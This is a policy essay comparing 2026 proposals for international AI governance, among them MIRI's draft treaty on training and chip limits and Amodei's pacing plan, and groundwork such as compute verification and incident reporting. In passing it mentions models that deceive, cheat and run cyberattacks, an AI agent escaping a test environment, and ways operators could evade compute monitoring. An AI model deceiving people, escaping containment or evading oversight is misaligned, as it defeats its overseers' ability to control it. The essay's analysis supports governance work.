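- National rules are moving in different directions, while companies, models and harms cross borders. Most states cannot regulate frontier AI themselves and will import rules that they had no part in writing.
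- Leading companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny and liability. Voluntary promises cannot replace public authority.
- Without deliberate governance, AI will widen the gaps between countries in compute, data, talent and bargaining power.

Like Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel in 2023, they conclude that the world needs an international agency. A national regulator could deal with some of these problems, since it could hold companies to account and might start work sooner than a new agency, but it could do much less about conflicting rules or countries having no say in them.

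Chesterman and Hall also think that what Kingdon calls a policy window is opening. Public worry about AI is growing, and they want advocates to use it to build institutions before the worry fades or a crisis forces governments to act. They may be right about public opinion, but a policy window also requires willing governments.

Their International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build up their own regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and they do not propose that it inspect companies or bind states. The agency is therefore closer to the scientific and coordinating bodies in Maas and Villalobos's list than to an international regulator.

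These limits make the agency safer to create early, because Ball's fear of locking in the wrong rules hardly applies to an agency that issues no binding ones. The concern that a weak body could crowd out a stronger one remains, and Chesterman and Hall do not answer it.

They would start with committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies rather than wait for a universal treaty. Countries such as Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could build momentum. They think the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but that the start should not wait for them. They see the main conflict as one between public authority and private companies, with all states on the same side. This view understates the disagreement between governments, since the White House rejects global regulation of American companies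 on principle.

### Arrangements that are already forming

Chesterman and Hall worry that a crisis will come before the right institutions exist, while Gabriel Accascina, writing in the same month, worries that the wrong ones are already forming. He observes that the UN deals almost entirely with how countries receive and use AI. No UN staff can examine a laboratory's work or evaluate a training run.

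Meanwhile, AI laboratories and the governments that host them are making their own arrangements. In the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later let roughly a hundred American institutions use it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also had to postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and release it in restricted tiers, because officials found it had similar capabilities. Accascina expects officials to keep extending such arrangements because that will always be easier than building a multilateral alternative.

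The evidence that these arrangements are getting harder to change is mixed. The White House reversed much of its decision about Anthropic within weeks. But the American and British government institutes that test frontier models have lasted longer, and the American one changed its name but kept testing after Trump took office. Companies and testers may keep cooperating out of habit even when individual decisions are reversed.

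Accascina proposes a small remedy. The UN would set up a permanent evaluation unit using existing assets such as its International Computing Centre, and invite AI companies to extend their voluntary testing agreements with the UK and US governments to this unit. He asks why two countries should have this assurance when the other 191 UN members do not. The companies might agree because a UN evaluation would give them a credential to show customers and governments elsewhere.

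He asks for much less than his historical argument suggests. He describes 1953 to 1957 as a short window in which the two nuclear powers accepted mutual visibility and set the design of the IAEA for the next 70 years. But the agency's main inspection powers came only in 1970 and 1997, and it never inspected the superpowers as intrusively as it inspected other states. This history supports his idea that a modest body can come first, but it does not show that founding one before the window closes will lead the strongest states to admit inspectors.

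### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty is instead based on the view that developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they want states to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers have learned how to control it, which could take decades.

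The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Its main terms are:

- **Training.** States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, states would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
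- **Research.** States would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Decisions.** The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states could later join. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body. In an emergency, that body's director could change a threshold for 30 days.
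- **Enforcement.** Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could take further steps to disrupt a project.

This regulator would have more power than any other proposed in 2026. The limit on training is also strict, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. A developer who hid a cluster just under the chip limit would therefore need at least two years to exceed the training limit, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

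The argument for starting now is that training is becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The hidden cluster could then train in a week a model that would take it two years today. Each year without a treaty therefore makes dangerous training easier to hide. The ban on research is meant to slow this trend once the treaty is in force.

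Scher and colleagues give three further reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more intrusive inspection. Governments may also start building secret facilities as they come to see AI as a source of power.

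All this implies that an agreement should come as early as possible, but Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for one does not exist. They want a text ready for when it does, and they suggest that governments begin with less demanding measures. They also admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks through inspections and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

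Whether those sacrifices are justified depends mostly on how likely and how near one thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk far below 10% would need more evidence before agreeing to stop AI progress for decades. Even those who accept the premise have to consider how long a treaty takes to put into effect. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to find and move their chips, whereas the IAEA needed five years from its opening to its first inspection. If superintelligence is two or three years away, a treaty would help only if governments acted much faster than they did with nuclear energy.

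### What company leaders and employees asked for

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that AI needed a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July he wrote in the Financial Times that he wanted "a US-led international forum". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would agree standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. It would also make AI available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules.

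Altman thus asked for a forum, but one that could penalize rule-breakers by withholding AI from them. He left open how anyone would check compliance. Chesterman and Hall thought his plan better than leaving each country to improvise, but noted that he did not mention the UN.

Company executives had made a related offer at a G7 summit in France that June, proposing that governments share some oversight with the companies through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 to accept only if governments and civil society also helped set the standards and the results were enforceable.

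On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter concerned automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

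The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and also read it as preparation for future coordination. The letter is therefore a call for groundwork, and someone who opposes pushing for a regulator now could have signed it. Some coverage made it sound stronger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it as urging an international framework capable of slowing AI development.

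Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though without halting training. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
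2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In these steps, Amodei asks for coordination and national regulation but does not propose an international regulator. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concentrates on legislation and suggests five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

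In the September essay, Amodei also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two would give researchers something useful to study. If he is right, the ignorance at the heart of the Collingridge dilemma was a good reason to wait in 2023 but is now a reason to gain time for research. However, this is an argument for slowing development, and it would apply equally if national laws did the slowing.

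### What UN leaders asked for

Secretary-General Guterres has moved closer to asking for a regulator. In his farewell speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "credible and independent oversight" (Slodkowski, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, 2026). On 24 November he repeated the call to the Security Council and asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He has not explained who would carry out the oversight or what powers they would have.

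When a journalist asked Guterres in September whether world leaders should hold an AI summit the following week, he replied that there was no time to prepare one properly. He favoured a serious summit "at the right moment", according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*.

His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will decide whether to continue the effort. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, wants AI regulated like nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the interview, adds that she wants governments to start now and thinks the United States and China must agree on AI's future. She names no agency, inspectors or treaty, so the comparison conveys more about how serious she thinks the danger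 is than about what institution she wants.

Other candidates were more specific about institutions but wanted less control. Olara Otunnu of Uganda proposed a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI (TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubted that his agency was a suitable template, because so many actors develop AI models. He preferred a "collaborative platform" for agreeing rules of behaviour, according to Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*. Grossi's objection is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because few companies can train frontier models.

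The table applies the two tests for a regulator to each proposal.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Could it inspect an unwilling developer? | Could it bind a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman and Hall | An agency for evidence, standards and advice | No | No |
| Accascina | A UN evaluation unit | No, companies would volunteer | No |
| Scher and colleagues | A regulator | Yes | Yes, if the state joins |
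| Altman, July | A forum | Unclear | Only by withholding AI |
| Employees' letter | Groundwork | No | No |
| Amodei | National rules and coordination | Only if national law allows it | Unclear |
| Guterres | A framework with independent oversight | Unclear | Unclear |
| A-Baki | Regulation, with no institution named | Unclear | Unclear |

Only MIRI clearly asks for an international regulator. The other proposals show wide support for doing something international soon.

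### Could a coalition without the United States and China restrain frontier AI?

Chesterman and Hall would start with countries that share the roughly 10% of leading supercomputer capacity outside the United States and China. A coalition of these countries could not enter an American or Chinese data centre or stop a training run there. It could at most influence developers from outside.

The coalition could use access to its markets as influence by requiring safety tests before companies sell a model to its citizens, as the EU already does in part. Companies might then test all their models to the same standard. But a company could instead keep a model out of those markets and continue to train and use it elsewhere, so market rules restrain sales better than they restrain development.

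Supply chains offer stronger leverage. Japan and South Korea make equipment, materials and memory chips that AI developers need. The Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and Taiwan, which produces chips, matter even more, though neither is on Chesterman and Hall's list. Together these suppliers could slow frontier training considerably. Doing so would hurt them badly, however, because many rely on American military protection and some of their products contain technology whose export the United States controls. None of them has threatened to cut off American developers over AI safety.

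Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore depends heavily on other countries, although they cannot impose one without the United States and China. This supports Chesterman and Hall's wish to involve other countries early, provided the aim is to prepare for a wider agreement.

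Amodei would begin instead with the United States and other democracies. According to Fudan University, his June 2026 essay had already described a coalition of American allies that would coordinate on AI risks and tighten controls on chip exports. A coalition that included the United States would cover about three quarters of leading supercomputer capacity and most frontier companies, so it could slow frontier development for a time. It would still have to deal with China, which would not have helped write the rules.

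The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies lacks legitimacy, and contrasts it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. But it acknowledges that inclusive talks can fail when compliance is hard to verify. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and the negotiations collapsed.

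A coalition of willing states can collect evidence, train regulators and develop shared tests, and this work would be useful even if the United States and China never joined. To limit frontier training, the coalition would need at least the United States, and it would probably need China too for the limit to last more than a few months.

### Do campaigns create political will?

One reply to Leicht was that a campaign that fails this year may still change what governments want later. The invented numbers from the earlier model show why this matters. Preparing first produced an effective body 32% of the time. Suppose that an early push has no chance of immediate success but raises the later chance by five percentage points. The probability then becomes

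0.8 × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.36.

A campaign that is certain to fail at first can therefore be worthwhile if it makes governments more willing to support an international regulatory body and doesn't detract from groundwork. It is hard to find out whether campaigns meet these conditions.

Advocates' best-known example of success is the campaign against landmines. Six non-governmental organisations launched it in 1992. In 1996, talks within an existing UN weapons convention failed to produce a ban, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one separately. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. The campaigners had made the suffering of civilians hard to ignore and had worked closely with sympathetic governments, so it is reasonable to give them much of the credit for the speed.

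The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though American policy moved closer to it under some presidents. The ban also had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Landmines had visible victims and limited military value for most of the states that gave them up, and the treaty set up no permanent inspection body. Even so, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, which suggests that the political will a campaign creates can weaken when governments feel threatened.

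Campaigners used a similar approach against nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning them, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A push for an AI regulator would probably end more like this, because the states with the most to give up may also stay out. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013, has not secured a binding treaty. Xinhua reports that Guterres was still asking governments to open negotiations on one in November 2026.

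Great powers have sometimes acted amid public pressure. In the 1950s, people in many countries protested against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Their leaders also wanted to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis, so the protests alone cannot explain the agreement. The three governments could still develop weapons by testing underground, so public pressure may have helped to win the limit that was easiest for them to accept.

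Events in 2026 provide some early evidence about AI. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, encouraged similar steps across the industry. The United States and China also agreed on their channel for AI incidents. These changes followed both a wave of advocacy and the summer's hacking by AI agents, and nobody can yet separate their effects.

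The advocacy also met resistance. Boston 25 News reports that Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Yet the US and Chinese governments agreed to the incident channel within two weeks of the essay.

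Campaigns thus seem to help produce agreements among willing states and speed up measures that require little sacrifice from powerful states. The evidence that they can persuade great powers to accept intrusive inspection is much weaker. Like the earlier historical cases, famous campaigns are a biased sample.

### How company interests affect company proposals

Company leaders have commercial reasons to want coordination. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. A common limit would remove that disadvantage. It could also protect the leading companies from competitors that want to catch up. Large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones.

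The timing gives outsiders another reason for suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share offering before Amodei published his September essay, and that xAI had raised $20 billion. Investors may see a call for caution as a sign of responsible management or as an advertisement for the power of the company's products.

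Such motives do not make the proposals wrong. Scher and colleagues, who have no frontier model to sell, want much stricter limits than any company does. Companies also disagree with each other. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, although a shared limit might have protected Meta from rivals too.

Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than his general warnings, because the evaluators could embarrass Anthropic and delay its releases. His support for restricting chip sales to China is weaker evidence, because the restrictions do Anthropic little harm and hamper its foreign competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. This may be sound security policy, but it also suits an American AI company.

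Altman's forum raises a similar problem. If access to advanced AI depends on following the forum's rules, American companies would supply the reward for compliance and have a strong interest in what the rules are. Having governments and civil society share in setting standards, as Brookings demands, would reduce this risk.

Critics also think that company leaders leave out the options that would hurt their companies most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but he believes that Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices makes up for it. Governments can't settle that disagreement by relying on either side's account, and they would get better evidence from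 evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

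## What groundwork can be done before a regulator exists?

Governments need to find and train evaluators before they can send them into companies. That takes time, but it can begin before states create a regulator. Governments and researchers can also develop ways to check compliance, agree on tests and draft texts. If this groundwork exists when a policy window opens, the regulator could start work much sooner.

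### The argument for preparing first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on being able to regulate later. They assume that AI as significant as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it, that its military uses will lead governments to oversee it in some way, and that governments need years to build the capacity to do so well. They would accept a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted because it would matter so much in the other 5% of cases.

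The claim about lead times matters most, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within weeks would lose little by waiting. The IAEA took two years to hire its first inspector, which supports Winter and Bullock. Their willingness to spend almost without limit is less convincing, because money does not immediately produce experts.

In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) warned that a UN project could draw scarce experts away from national regulation. They also thought that a UN regulator without reliable ways to check safety would have no clear course of action, and that overreaching early could lead important governments and companies to dismiss the UN. They thought binding international rules would take "years of capacity and trust-building".

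Until a regulator exists, Hausenloy and Dennis wanted the UN to consult widely, promote common norms and leave technical testing to others. States could turn national practices into international agreements once those practices had worked in several countries. Hausenloy and Dennis considered a scientific panel like the IPCC the most promising first step, and the UN created such a panel two years later. They also planned for a draft universal declaration on AI to be ready for the 2024 UN summit, which proved too optimistic.

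Winter and Bullock write about national governments. They oppose a treaty banning frontier AI development, but they tell people who want one to support the same preparations while campaigning for it. Their reasoning also applies to an international regulator, because its inspectors would rely on national laws for access and on national institutes for experienced staff.

Much of the work would also be useful whatever kind of institution followed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to choose between a treaty that restricts the most advanced AI to a few states, verified limits on everyone, and a single international organisation that controls the leading systems. They expect several policies to be useful in all three cases. Detecting large training runs is probably one of them, since each arrangement would fail if a state could secretly build what it had promised not to.

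### Verification methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing matches its description and follows the rules. They also have to confirm that the state has no undeclared work at known data centres and no hidden data centres.

Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, describes six largely independent ways to do this:

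- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Inspectors could use whistleblowers and interviews soonest, because these need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Whistleblowers also need legal protection. Winter and Bullock note that California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks, and that EU law generally does not protect people who report dangers that break no EU law.

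The technical methods are less ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the chip-based and external devices until research advances substantially.

Two papers from 2026 show what that research involves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to check whether a known data centre has done undeclared work:

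1. Inspectors record all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. They store each piece as a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, together with the time.
2. The operator declares which jobs the data centre ran.
3. When inspectors ask, the operator has to show that those jobs account for the recorded traffic.

The method does not establish whether the declared jobs were allowed, and it cannot find a hidden data centre.

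Inspectors who rerun a job also need to know whether a different result means cheating. Small rounding differences between runs can give a dishonest operator an excuse for a mismatch, or a place to hide messages. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an inspector who knows certain details of the original run can exactly reproduce language model outputs on four types of Nvidia chip. This removes one excuse, but the result applies to running finished models, not training them.

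Early work on hardware could save the most time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of these is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. The paper cites an estimate that such meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If serious development began at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip production may be spread across more companies, which would make the meters harder to impose.

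Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. It would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with IAEA inspections.

Some of the IAEA's verification tools could be adapted for AI before a regulator exists. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools and discussed three in detail. The most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

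Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, since developers already publish documents about their models' capabilities and risks. Complete inventories of a data centre's hardware are less feasible because they require a central authority that can demand them. The IAEA compares states' declarations with its inspectors' findings and with public information. AI researchers can start collecting public information now, so that a future inspectorate can check the first declarations against it.

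### Tracking large computing sites

A list of large data centres would make it easier to notice when a state leaves one out of its declaration. Ansari notes that power meters can indicate how much computing a site is doing and that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat. But climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake them for AI training. Krawec lists satellite and thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for further research.

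Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But false alarms could be common. If inspectors monitored 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 19 training jobs and 49 others. Fewer than three in ten flagged jobs would be training. The software could perform worse when operators disguise their work, but researchers have not systematically tested this.

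### Shared tests and incident reports

States can't carry out an agreement that requires a safety test until they have developed the test. Hausenloy and Dennis note that the International Civil Aviation Organization takes about two years to adopt a new standard. AI tests can become outdated in less time. Governments therefore need practice developing new tests together, as well as a set of finished ones.

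Governments already have some experience testing AI models together. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises, and the British and American institutes share results and have tested some models together before release. Winter and Bullock find almost no public opposition to more testing, and OpenAI has proposed a larger role for the American institute. Yet the United States still does not require testing, and Winter and Bullock report that bills to create a federal testing system were given no serious chance of passing.

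Incident reporting would help governments learn from accidents and near misses, but it requires common definitions. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment but does no damage, one government might report an incident while another ignores it. Settling such cases in advance would spare negotiators an argument during a crisis.

Experts surveyed and interviewed for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, thought states could cooperate most easily on incident reporting, common categories of risk and capacity-building. None of these requires states to share sensitive technical details. This student research report focuses on Latin America and gives expert opinion, so it is weak evidence of what the US or China would accept. The two countries' new channel for AI incidents is better evidence, although it is for urgent messages and is not yet a common reporting system.

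The EU already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. No organisation is yet an obvious choice to run a worldwide reporting scheme. Ebner and colleagues suggest the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but people they interviewed worried about UN agencies' funding.

### Trained officials and national institutes

In 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis wrote that only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating advanced models. They cited estimates that about 100 researchers worldwide were dedicated to AI safety in 2022, while more than 100,000 worked on making AI more capable. With so few specialists available, a new regulator would have had to hire them from the national bodies it depended on. Training more people in advance speeds up recruitment without weakening those bodies.

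Britain has gone further than most countries in building AI expertise within government. Winter and Bullock report that its AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and that British governments have made hiring from frontier companies one of the institute's main targets. Governments in Washington and Brussels have struggled to compete with company salaries. Slow hiring also makes recruitment harder, as does pressure in Brussels to balance the nationalities of staff. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

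Good staff still need access to the models. The British institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so a company could withdraw. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock were still asking Congress to write the American institute into law and fund it properly. Until a law gives national institutes access, they can train future inspectors but can't give them much practice dealing with unwilling companies.

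### Knowledge of other countries' capabilities

Karnofsky recommended gathering intelligence on foreign AI to prepare without committing to rules. Governments need to know roughly how many chips their rivals have, where their largest sites are and what their best models can do. Otherwise, negotiators may spend the first months arguing about what each side already has. In 1946, Baruch's demand for a survey of Soviet resources became part of the dispute over international control of atomic energy.

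Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why this knowledge also affects what states can agree on. A state needs enough warning to respond to cheating, as with Iran's breakout time, and it has to consider where it would stand if the agreement collapsed. Both depend on how advanced each side already is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits might be easiest to agree on before one country has a large lead it does not want to give up.

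Intelligence may convince a government that a rival has a secret site, but the government may be unable to prove it without revealing how it found out. Baker and colleagues therefore warn that third parties would find such evidence hard to verify. Public information and shared test results usefully complement intelligence because a government can cite them openly to support an accusation.

Leicht also wants smaller powers to be better informed. He thinks the negotiating experience of Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India could be useful in a crisis, but fears that they will be unprepared for one. Expert briefings and information from governments that know more could help them mediate, and they would not need their own frontier laboratories to do so.

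### Informal diplomacy

Scientists and former officials can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. Ebner and colleagues think such talks can build trust and a common vocabulary but cannot replace binding rules.

Talks between scientists can give negotiators new technical options, as they did during the Cold War. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on nuclear weapons, suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December. But the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

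Chinese and Western scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several limits on AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Governments that later want such a limit could start from this proposal, but they would still need to turn it into a test that inspectors could apply.

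Who takes part affects what informal talks can achieve. Ebner and colleagues found that experts trusted companies least of all the groups involved, although companies know most about the technology. The researchers recommend inviting engineers instead of the policy staff companies usually send. Engineers can better explain whether a proposed check would work, though they may be less free to speak for their employers.

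### Draft texts for a crisis

Leicht expects leaders to negotiate important AI agreements at emergency summits, with little time to read long proposals. He wants specialists to keep short texts ready "in the drawer". Each text should address a narrow problem in the language of the officials who would have to carry it out, and should be useful even if leaders reject the rest of a package.

This groundwork calls for many modest drafts, each covering a different crisis. One might respond to a cyberattack by AI agents and another to the theft of a dangerous model. Leicht admits that these drafts will be less satisfying than a complete theory of AI governance and won't address some people's worst fears. But he cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of what can happen when leaders negotiate in a charged atmosphere and push expert advice aside.

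MIRI's draft treaty is far from this ideal because its main provisions support one another. Leaders could still adopt parts of it separately. For example, they might adopt its requirement to declare large clusters of chips without its ban on large training runs.

A draft saves time only if people have tested it. Officials could rehearse a crisis using the text, find the terms that cause confusion, and keep revising it as AI changes.

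### An agreement to report very large training runs

Suppose that after a serious incident the United States and China agree to tell each other about every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, without banning such runs or creating a regulator. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

Some rough arithmetic shows what the reports would cover. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed and the run lasts 90 days, the developer needs

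10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw roughly 45 megawatts, around 300 times the average power used to train BLOOM, a language model released in 2022. A training run of this size at one site would be hard to hide, so the agreement is a plausible place to start.

For the reports to begin on the day of signing, several things would have to exist already:

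1. **A definition.** Both sides would need to know which operations count. A developer might train a model in stages, or use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one. Baker and colleagues have outlined ways to account for duplicated operations, but the governments would have to choose one.
2. **A legal duty.** Each government would need the power to demand the figures from its companies.
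3. **A form and a secure channel.** Officials would have to know what to report and how soon, and how to protect commercial and military secrets.
4. **Trained staff.** Somebody on each side would have to recognise an implausible report and ask the right questions.
5. **Independent evidence.** A list of large sites, with estimates of their power use, would give officials something to compare with the declarations.
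6. **A procedure for disputes.** The two governments would need to agree who answers a question, by when, and what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory.

A change of government can quickly undo preparations, as happened in the United States. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report on safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a law on defence production. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A future agreement would therefore need a new legal basis, preferably one that a single president could not remove so easily.

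Definitions can also become outdated. Winter and Bullock point to California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage and veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. In an agreement between two countries, a joint technical group could do the same.

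Independent evidence is the weakest item. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on compute figures that companies report themselves. Officials could check these against power use, cloud companies' billing records and information from whistleblowers. These checks might expose a large false declaration, but a developer could spread a training run over ten sites with about 3,200 chips each. Each site would then draw only 4.5 megawatts and look much more like an ordinary data centre.

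The agreement can start only once its slowest essential item is ready. If the governments had everything else but needed two years to agree on a definition, hiring more staff would not produce the first report sooner. The agreement could start without meters inside chips, provided the governments understood that early reports would make concealment harder but not impossible.

### Objections to groundwork

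Governments can use preparation to postpone a decision. A government that dislikes a treaty can ask for another year of research on verification, and repeated expert meetings can look like progress. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if AI begins to cause severe danger. Groundwork is less likely to become an excuse for delay when it has a definite product, such as a working device or a text that leaders can accept or reject.

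Groundwork can also help states compete. Better tests show a government where it is ahead, and intelligence about a rival's chips can help it plan export controls. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American national laboratory develop methods for verifying a treaty, so that the US government's own project to build AI with human-level general abilities could still change course. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that verification tools could serve harmful purposes and that published research could help people evade checks.

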